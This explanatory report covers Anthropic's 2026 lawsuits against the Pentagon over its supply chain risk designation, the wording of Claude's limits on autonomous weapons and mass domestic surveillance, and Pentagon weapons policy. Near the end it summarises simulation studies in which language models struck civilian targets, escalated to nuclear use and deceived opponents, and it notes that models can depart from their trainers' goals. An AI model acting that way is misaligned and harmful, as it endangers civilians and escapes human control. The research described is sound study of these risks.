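# Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance in its lawsuit against the Pentagon

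## What is the dispute, and how did it reach the courts?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company whose main product is Claude, a large language model. Such a program learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write, and carry out tasks, some with little human direction. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The department responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems for fear of sabotage or subversion. Anthropic sued in two courts. One ruled for the company in August 2026, and the other ruled for the government a month later.

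The department, commonly called the Pentagon after its headquarters, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, so both cases are named *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Pete Hegseth is its secretary. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the department, mostly by email with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

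Both limits are in Anthropic's usage policy, the part of its terms that lists what customers agree not to do with Claude. Customers may not use it for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved in the decision. They also may not use it for mass domestic surveillance, the large-scale collection or analysis of information about people in the United States. The policy for military customers was looser than the commercial one in other respects, but it always contained both limits.

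### Military use before the dispute

The fullest account of the undisputed facts is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's versions of the model for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's business partners.

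The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, cleared Claude for the most sensitive categories of unclassified cloud work. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work. In August Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

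Both limits applied throughout. The Pentagon's records contain no mention of a supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

### The talks and the deadline

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new platform for giving its staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it would first have to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Between December 4, 2025, and March 4, 2026, Amodei and Michael argued about this by email and exchanged draft contract language. Lin described these private negotiations as "staid and respectful". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong supplier.

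The two sides were less patient in public. On January 9 Hegseth ordered officials to write an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Later that month Amodei published a long essay that touched on surveillance and autonomous weapons and called for "bright red lines". Newspapers began to report on the talks, citing unnamed sources, which annoyed both negotiators.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. Heck later described the meeting to the court, and the government did not contest her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's worries "understandable" and did not suggest that the models were unsafe or insecure. But he said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5:00 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, everyone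 affiliated with the Pentagon and every other agency. Alternatively, he said, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei responded publicly on February 26. He wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

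### The posts of February 27

Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Donald Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social media platform, that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". Agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that had tried to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", and he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out.

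A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and of wanting "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", a charge the company denies. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also announced that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The company would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months.

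The two sides were still negotiating even then. According to an unnamed source in Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal when Hegseth posted. That evening the company said it would go to court. On the morning of March 4, Michael wrote to Amodei about new contract language, saying, "I think we are very close here."

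Michael made the case for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The letter reached Anthropic on March 4, five days after Hegseth had publicly announced the decision. On March 5 the Pentagon confirmed that the designation was "effective immediately", according to Fortune's *pentagon officially defines anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

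### What a designation does, and why there are two

Supply chain laws address the risk that someone will tamper with equipment or software a government buys, or plant a hidden function in it, to spy on the system or make it fail. This can happen before or after the sale. A designation lets officials exclude the suspect supplier, both as a direct seller and as a subcontractor. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments. Axios gave the Chinese equipment maker Huawei as an example. Anthropic, a domestic company with a security clearance, was an odd fit for the label from the start.

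Hegseth used two separate laws against it, and Anthropic received a notice under each, in almost the same words.

One law is Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, a defense procurement law that grew out of a 2010 act of Congress. It covers the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command of forces or weapons. It defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify committees of Congress.

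The other is Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit explained how it works in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). An agency head may use it to bar contracts with a supplier and subcontracts that rely on that supplier. It requires much the same written findings as Section 3252, but the danger may come from "any person", a wider term than "adversary". Normally the supplier is told of the plan beforehand and can respond. If the agency head finds an urgent national security interest, the agency can exclude the supplier first and hear its response afterwards. Anthropic could contest the decision only after it had taken effect.

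The 2018 act is also why Anthropic had to go to two courts. A company has 60 days to challenge a Section 4713 exclusion in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, and Congress barred every other court from reviewing it. Anthropic therefore challenged the Section 3252 designation and the two social media posts in a federal trial court in California, and the Section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit.

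Michael has attributed the split partly to tactics. In an interview reported by Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, he accused Anthropic of shopping for a friendly forum in California and called the Washington case "the more important one". The choice of California may well have been tactical, but there are two cases because the Pentagon invoked both laws.

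### The effects on Anthropic

Legally, the Section 3252 designation was fairly narrow. The government told the California court that the designation excluded Anthropic from procurements involving national security systems. Trump's and Hegseth's posts also barred the company from other agencies and required defense contractors to drop it even for work unrelated to those systems. Lin observed that nothing in Section 3252 allows the secretary to do either.

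Federal agencies began acting on the posts the day they appeared, when the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI service for federal agencies and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Treasury announced on March 2 that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the nuclear stockpile, sent Anthropic stop-work orders. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove the company's products from all systems and networks within 180 days and to write the prohibition into current and future contracts. The Pentagon also canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

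The measures also hurt Anthropic's private business. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with questions and doubts. One partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that, if the measures stood in full, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue. Anthropic made this forecast while asking for relief, and most of it remained untested because the court intervened early.

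The government did not break with Anthropic completely either. In April Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, and a program for using it in cyber defense. Senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it, and according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was beginning to deploy Mythos.

### The two lawsuits

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. In California, it argued that the government had punished it for its speech, denied it a hearing beforehand and gone beyond what procurement law allows. Its petition in Washington made similar arguments against the Section 4713 designation.

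Anthropic won one early ruling and lost another. On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked the posts and the Section 3252 designation while the case continued. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers. On April 8 three D.C. Circuit judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, declined to suspend the Section 4713 designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026), but agreed to hear the case quickly. The Section 4713 designation therefore stayed in force, which was enough to keep Anthropic out of military work.

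The two courts again reached opposite results in their final rulings. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in the California case. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's challenge 2–1, with Henderson dissenting.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the request in a brief warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision...*). Full courts seldom agree to such requests, but Morse thinks a rehearing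 is likely because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). By early December 2026 there was no news of an order on the petition.

### The end of the Pentagon's use of Claude

The Pentagon kept removing Claude while the judges deliberated. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on the Maven Smart System, a military data platform from the software company Palantir, had moved months earlier. Vincent also quotes him as saying that relying on a single model was a mistake, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". That autumn the Pentagon stated that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products",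 including in Maven. A win for Anthropic on rehearing could lift the remaining designation, but it would not require the Pentagon to use Claude again, because even Lin, who ruled for the company, held that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

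## What did the two limits forbid, and what did they allow?

By early 2026 Anthropic was willing to allow every lawful military use of Claude outside the two limits. It is hard to tell exactly what those limits covered, because the company worded them a little differently each time and never gave a number for what counted as "mass" surveillance.

### The policy for government customers

Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it has never offered a model to any customer without a usage policy. According to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the California case, the commercial policy forbids customers, among other things, to sell illegal drugs, traffic people, exploit cyber vulnerabilities, design weapons or watch people without their consent. Armed forces and intelligence agencies routinely do several of these things.

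Anthropic therefore wrote an addendum that lets government customers use Claude to analyze lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which civilian customers may not do. By January 2026 the policy for Pentagon work also permitted offensive cyber operations (attacks on an opponent's computer systems) and "certain intelligence collection", according to facts that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed. Claude Gov was also less likely than the commercial model to refuse requests about classified documents, military operations or threats.

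Judge Lin wrote that the policy "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". She took those words from Anthropic's evidence, and the past tense suggests that they describe the clause rather than quote it. In Washington, Anthropic's lawyers described a broader ban on using Claude "in connection with" either activity, "among other things", so the Pentagon's version still contained other restrictions when the talks began in autumn 2025.

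The two sides describe the Pentagon's acceptance of these terms differently. Anthropic wrote in its complaint that the Pentagon "had previously agreed to those same conditions". Lin said more narrowly that the companies whose platforms carried Claude agreed to the policy. Michael's memorandum of March 2 likewise refers to terms of service in a contract with "our Prime contractor".

### What Anthropic gave up

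At first, the Pentagon's request for "all lawful uses" covered only GenAI.mil. Later in 2025, according to Anthropic, the Pentagon extended the demand to every existing and future deployment of Claude and sent partial contract language to that effect.

Lin did not list the restrictions that Anthropic agreed to drop, but the commercial policy suggests what they were. They probably included the ban on designing weapons and the general ban on watching foreigners without their consent, because both would conflict with the offer to permit every lawful use with two exceptions. In its February 27 *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, the company said it supported "all lawful uses of AI for national security" apart from the two exceptions.

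The limits allowed many military and intelligence uses. In a statement Anthropic published on February 26, Amodei said the Pentagon and other security agencies were already using Claude for intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. He supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions, and called partially autonomous weapons, "like those used today in Ukraine", vital to the defense of democracy. In its complaint, Anthropic adds that Claude can support military operations and help officials make decisions when time is short. These descriptions don't exclude operations that kill people, but Anthropic ruled out killing without a human in the decision.

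### How the wording varies

| Where the wording appears | Weapons | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for Pentagon work, as quoted by Lin | "lethal autonomous warfare" | "mass surveillance of Americans" |
| Anthropic, February 26 | "fully autonomous weapons" | "mass domestic surveillance" |
| Anthropic, February 27 | "fully autonomous weapons" | "mass domestic surveillance of Americans" |
| Anthropic, California complaint, March 9 | "lethal autonomous warfare", in places "without human oversight" | "surveillance of Americans en masse"; also surveillance of "U.S. persons at scale" |
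| Anthropic, Washington brief, April 22 | "lethal autonomous warfare" | "mass surveillance of Americans"; also "domestic mass surveillance" |

Lin used the court papers' terms when she summarized the dispute in her own words. Anthropic's *Petition for Review* (2026), the short filing that opened the Washington case, does not state the limits. Anthropic attached Hegseth's February 27 post, in which he demanded "full, unrestricted access" to the models for "every LAWFUL purpose".

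The February 26 statement is the only one of these documents that defines fully autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote that such weapons "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". A missile that steers itself to its target does not meet that definition if a soldier chose the target.

"Lethal autonomous warfare" is wider than "fully autonomous weapons" in one way and narrower in another. "Warfare" could include a system that picks targets for other weapons to strike, even if Claude isn't in the weapons themselves. But "lethal" seems to exclude an interceptor that shoots down missiles or unmanned drones, which would count as a fully autonomous weapon if it operated on its own. Anthropic appears to have accepted that exception, since its complaint cites an NBC News article of February 25 headlined "Anthropic says U.S. military can use its AI systems for missile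 defense".

The complaint's phrase "without human oversight" seems to permit a weapon that chooses its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it. The operator oversees the weapon but does not make each decision to attack. Amodei's definition probably permits it too, since the operator is not out of the loop "entirely". Neither document mentions supervised weapons, so both readings are inferences.

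Anthropic's descriptions of the weapons limit also differed on how directly Claude had to be involved. On February 27 it objected to the use of its models "in" fully autonomous weapons. In the complaint it doubted that Claude would be safe if used to "support" lethal autonomous warfare, and its Washington brief said the policy barred uses "in connection with" such warfare. An engineer who uses Claude to write code for a drone that runs on other software has used Claude in connection with a weapon but not in one. Read literally, the broadest wording would rule out even research. Amodei nevertheless offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make autonomous weapons more reliable. He said the Pentagon did not accept the offer.

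Anthropic worded the surveillance limit in several ways, and whom it protects depends on the wording. A ban on domestic surveillance applies to a place, so it would protect a French student in Ohio but not an American living in Paris. A ban on surveillance of Americans would do the reverse. The February 27 phrase, "mass domestic surveillance of Americans", may protect neither of them if a lawyer reads both words as conditions. "U.S. persons", which Anthropic used once in its complaint, is a term from intelligence law that includes permanent residents as well as citizens. No version protects foreigners abroad. Anthropic probably did not intend any of these distinctions, since its Washington brief switches between "mass surveillance of Americans" and "domestic mass surveillance" within two pages, but a contract would need one wording.

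"Surveillance" is also ambiguous. It could mean only gathering information, or it could include analyzing information the government already has. Amodei plainly meant to include analysis. In his February 26 example, the government buys records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and AI combines them into a picture of a person's life. An official could answer that analyzing lawfully purchased records is not surveillance.

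### The drafts, from December to March

These ambiguities help explain how the talks could fail even though the Pentagon had said publicly that it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing humans from targeting decisions. Fortune (2026) reported the Pentagon's position on February 27 and added that the dispute might come down to how each side defined "autonomous" or "surveillance".

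Anthropic and the Pentagon held a negotiating meeting on December 4, 2025, the same day the emails between Amodei and Michael began. Michael later declared to the California court that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company "in real time" for permission to go beyond one of the limits. His account suggests that Anthropic was prepared to grant exceptions case by case. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in early December, Michael was outraged by Amodei's answer to a hypothetical question about using Claude to stop hypersonic missiles headed for the United States.

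The talks then stalled for several weeks, partly because Amodei fell ill, according to court records reported in *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026). On January 14 Michael wrote to restart them, hoping to engage with Amodei's "revised POV". Amodei's view had not changed, and on January 15 he sent a detailed explanation of Anthropic's proposed guardrails. He wrote that they came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

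Michael replied that the proposal was "just not workable", according to Dellinger (2026), in *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic*. He offered "one more chance to align on core principles", with legal language to follow. He also wrote that the Pentagon recognized "no distinction" between defensive and offensive weapons. Dellinger takes this to mean that Michael was rejecting Amodei's attempt to distinguish between them. If so, it ruled out a compromise that would have let Claude run interceptors without supervision but barred it from doing the same with weapons aimed at people.

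By mid-February, Amodei and Michael were arguing over contract wording. On February 15, Amodei wrote to Michael that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the exchange of legal language, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). He also explained that "all lawful uses" could not replace a surveillance limit because US law allows some domestic surveillance. A promise to obey the law would therefore permit some of the surveillance Anthropic wanted to forbid.

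The Pentagon sent new language shortly before Hegseth's deadline of February 27. Anthropic said publicly that the language made "virtually no progress" on either limit. A spokesperson told Fortune that the Pentagon had paired apparent compromises with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". On February 26, the day before Hegseth announced the designation, Amodei told Michael that the Pentagon's wording seemed to "completely remove our redlines". This time Anthropic was objecting to the surrounding clauses, since a qualification in one part of a contract can permit a use that another part forbids. This is Anthropic's account of the draft, and the Pentagon may have seen the same clauses as ordinary flexibility.

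One disputed phrase is known from an internal memo by Amodei that leaked in early March. According to the Robo Rhythms blog post *Amodei’s Leaked Memo Was Right and the Apology Was the Mistake*, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to delete a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He found the request "very suspicious" because the phrase described exactly the use that worried Anthropic most. A summary of the memo on the news site Coinlive places the request at the end of the negotiations and gives the phrase as "bulk acquisition and analysis of data". The difference matters because a ban on analysis would apply even to data the Pentagon had already bought. Both accounts are secondhand, and Amodei was describing his opponent's position to his own staff.

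The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that Amodei was again negotiating directly with Michael in early March, after Hegseth's post. Michael sent his "very close" email on March 4, after reviewing Anthropic's latest draft with the Pentagon's lawyers. He thanked Amodei for sending the draft quickly and appears to have attached updated contract language, which he hoped would work because he was "running out of time". Anthropic received the designation letter at 8:48 that evening.

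Lin found the email hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum of two days earlier, in which he called Anthropic "hostile" and an "unacceptable" risk. The email is good evidence that Michael thought the remaining gap was small, but much weaker evidence of which side had moved, because Lin described the attached language without quoting it. Judging from Amodei's memo, the phrase about bulk data is the most likely remaining obstacle.

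### The limits applied to three cases

Suppose Claude controls a drone that flies over a battlefield, identifies an enemy soldier and fires without any human taking part. The text of every version of the weapons limit directly forbids this. Small changes to the case make the answer uncertain, and the following two answers are inferences. If an operator is watching and can call off the attack, the limit probably does not apply. If the drone runs on other software and Claude only planned its patrol route, the February 27 wording would permit Claude's part, but the words "in connection with" might forbid it.

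The weapons limit would allow Claude to study intelligence reports and produce a list of 50 buildings to strike, as long as an officer reviewed and approved the list. Amodei named intelligence analysis and operational planning among the existing uses of Claude, and the officer is a human in the loop. No version of the limit mentions target lists, so this too is an inference, though a strong one. The limit also does not specify how carefully the officer must review the list. An officer who approved all 50 targets in a minute would still be taking part in the decision, so the Pentagon could comply with the wording while leaving most of the judgment to Claude.

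In the last case, military investigators obtain a warrant and use Claude to search the messages of one suspect in the United States. The surveillance limit does not forbid this, because searching one person's messages is not "mass" surveillance under any of the limit's wordings. This reading relies on the ordinary meaning of "mass", since Anthropic's statements of the limit did not discuss searches under warrant. Other restrictions might once have applied, because the commercial policy forbids surveillance without consent and the Pentagon's version permitted only "certain" intelligence collection. Under the terms Anthropic offered in the talks, however, the search would be allowed as a lawful use.

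The answer could change if the investigators also searched the messages of everyone the suspect had written to, and then of everyone those people had written to. Within a few steps they would be reading the messages of thousands of Americans. At some point this becomes mass surveillance, but Anthropic did not say where. Further warrants would not resolve this, because Anthropic wrote both limits to exclude even lawful uses.

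## Why did Anthropic refuse to allow fully autonomous weapons?

Anthropic said it refused because AI models were not yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets on their own. It did not argue that such weapons are always wrong. Amodei made the case in emails to Michael and then publicly on February 26, in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

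### The reliability argument

Claude can absorb mistaken judgments from its training data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that language models can depart from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when a model acts with little or no supervision. In office work, someone can usually catch a bad answer before it does harm. With a fully autonomous weapon, no one is there to catch the mistake before a strike, and nobody can undo the strike afterward.

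Amodei told Michael that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake might be. He based this on Anthropic's own training and testing of the model. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a truck can kill the soldiers it is meant to protect, and Amodei wrote publicly that the company would not knowingly supply a product that endangers "America's warfighters and civilians".

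He also wrote that without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to show the "critical judgment" of professional troops, and that the guardrails they need "don't exist today". He did not describe those guardrails. A soldier using critical judgment may hold fire on a correctly identified enemy who is trying to surrender. A model could miss the attempt to surrender even if it were excellent at recognizing enemy soldiers.

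Amodei therefore concluded that Claude should not be used in such weapons for now. He accepted that they "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered joint research to make them more reliable, but he says the Pentagon did not accept the offer. Better technology could in principle remove his objection, but he did not publicly specify an error rate or test that a model would have to meet, so the Pentagon could not tell when the ban might end.

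"Reliable" can also mean two things. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on military AI that Trump signed in June, defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions". It uses "robustness" for maintaining performance outside the conditions a system was built for. Amodei's emails referred to Claude's "edge cases" and "failure modes", which suggests he was at least as worried about robustness as about reliability in this narrower sense. Unusual conditions are common in war, and enemies deliberately create more of them with decoys and jamming.

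Reliability was probably not Anthropic's only motive. In his January essay, Amodei discussed autonomous weapons together with surveillance and called for guardrails on both to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". More accurate weapons would not ease concern about what a government might do with them, and could increase it. Anthropic also told the California court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". In the February statement, however, Amodei based his case against autonomous weapons on reliability and oversight.

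Pentagon officials challenged Anthropic's right to impose the limit more than its technical judgment. Hegseth had called the company's concerns "understandable" two days before the statement. Michael responded to the statement by calling Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

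The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets by itself. That includes weapons that an operator watches and can stop, so the definition is wider than Amodei's, which covers only weapons that take humans out of the loop "entirely". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though it may steer itself to them.

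Both kinds must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment beforehand, by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what, so a person does not have to approve every shot. The weapon must then keep to the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions on and off.

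The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's center on the law of war, interprets the standard more specifically, as requiring that people remain able to understand a system, intervene in it and override it. The directive partly supports this reading by requiring that the military be able to deactivate a deployed AI system that behaves in unintended ways, although being able to stop a weapon is different from deciding on each attack.

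Allied armed forces use similarly flexible language. Britain's doctrine calls for human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to a comparison of the standards by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must all approve a weapon before formal development begins. Before it enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. By the second review, testers must have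 assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and lawyers must have reviewed it.

Michael is the under secretary for research and engineering, so he would be one of the three people deciding whether to develop an autonomous weapon that used Claude. His office also oversees the minimum reliability standards for autonomy in weapons.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. The table compares how the directive and Anthropic's limit apply to four kinds of weapon. Its answers for supervised weapons are inferences.

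| Kind of weapon | Who selects the target | Senior reviews | Anthropic's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | None | Allows it |
| Supervised, defending bases, ships or vehicles against missiles, drones and other equipment | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | None | Probably allows it |
| Supervised, for other lethal uses | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | Two | Probably allows it |
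| Unsupervised and lethal | The weapon | Two | Forbids it |

By exempting defensive systems, the Pentagon's directive distinguishes them from offensive weapons, at least in deciding which weapons need a senior review. Michael had told Amodei, in their argument over incoming missiles, that the Pentagon did not make that distinction.

Nothing in the directive bans autonomous weapons. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made this point about the 2012 version in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. It added that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text does not contain the phrase either. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through review. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023)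 that the revision imposed no major new limits and mainly made the procedure easier to follow. The drafters treated autonomy as a risk to manage. They wanted to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" and wrote that this did not mean "never engaging targets".

A weapon run by a large language model might still have trouble passing review, because the directive calls for technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. That concession helped Anthropic in court, but the term "black box" also describes a system whose decisions are hard to explain. If the reviewers took the requirement seriously, they could well have reached the same conclusion as Anthropic did in 2026.

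However, the directive lets officials decide that answer and change it. In "cases of urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior reviews. Anthropic's written limit had no such exception, although Michael says its leaders expected the Pentagon to call and ask for one.

### Whether the directive changed in 2026

Trump's June 5 memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have changed some of its rules in secret, since the memorandum called for a classified annex.

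The order worried some members of Congress. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the revised policy would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. He warned that enemies might manipulate hastily fielded systems into such attacks, and questioned whether 90 days was enough time for analysis. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the existing review works because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

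Michael Horowitz, who led the previous revision as a Pentagon official under President Biden, was less concerned. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he wanted Congress to write the human role into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has since approved a bill that would spell out what human judgment involves.

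Human Rights Watch wrote in March, in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), that Hegseth's January memo on AI had "apparently removed" the Pentagon's requirement for human judgment. This seems too strong, because Trump's order in June assumed that the directive was still in effect, and a Pentagon official cited it to NOTUS that month as current policy. The memo did put speed of adoption first, which showed the direction Hegseth favored.

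### Evidence from simulated wars

Anthropic's claim cannot be checked against a combat record. According to the Congressional Research Service report *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has put Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. The nearest evidence comes from simulated conflicts in which researchers put language models in command or asked them for advice.

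Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) comes closest to testing targeting. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises, set in three regions, in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose what to attack. All three models broke the law of war's requirement to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. The models also tolerated more harm as a crisis went on. Drinkall's average score for the civilian casualties they accepted rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

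Jensen, Reynolds, Atalan and colleagues (2025) tested seven models as advisers rather than commanders, using the 400 expert-written scenarios in their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. Models also often recommended milder action when advising China and Russia than when advising the United States and Britain. A commander who relied on one of these models would be acting partly on preferences that nobody in the chain of command had chosen.

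In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model chose to give way or withdraw, even when it was losing badly. Yet the models reasoned well about their opponents and deceived them skillfully. Payne's result suggests that greater intelligence will not by itself produce the restraint that Amodei attributed to professional troops.

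These studies support Anthropic's caution but don't settle the question. The models worked from written descriptions, while a weapon must interpret images and sensor signals. Payne and Jensen's team examined decisions by national leaders, which are very different from a drone's choice between two vehicles. A model may also behave differently when it treats the exercise as a game. Soldiers also kill civilians by mistake, so a fair test would compare models with people doing the same task.

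Another weakness of these experiments is that most of the models they tested were old by late 2026, and Amodei's claim was itself about the systems available that February. Simulations are also better at exposing a dangerous tendency than at proving that a system is safe. If a model attacks civilian targets in a simple exercise, the military has good reason to keep it away from weapons. But passing such an exercise does not meet the directive's standard, which requires a system to work as expected against an enemy who is adapting to it.

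The evidence also has little bearing on autonomous weapons that do not use language models. Just Security points to Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s. Homing in on radar signals is a much narrower task than deciding who is a combatant, so Amodei's claim about "frontier AI systems" could be right without being an argument against the Harpy.

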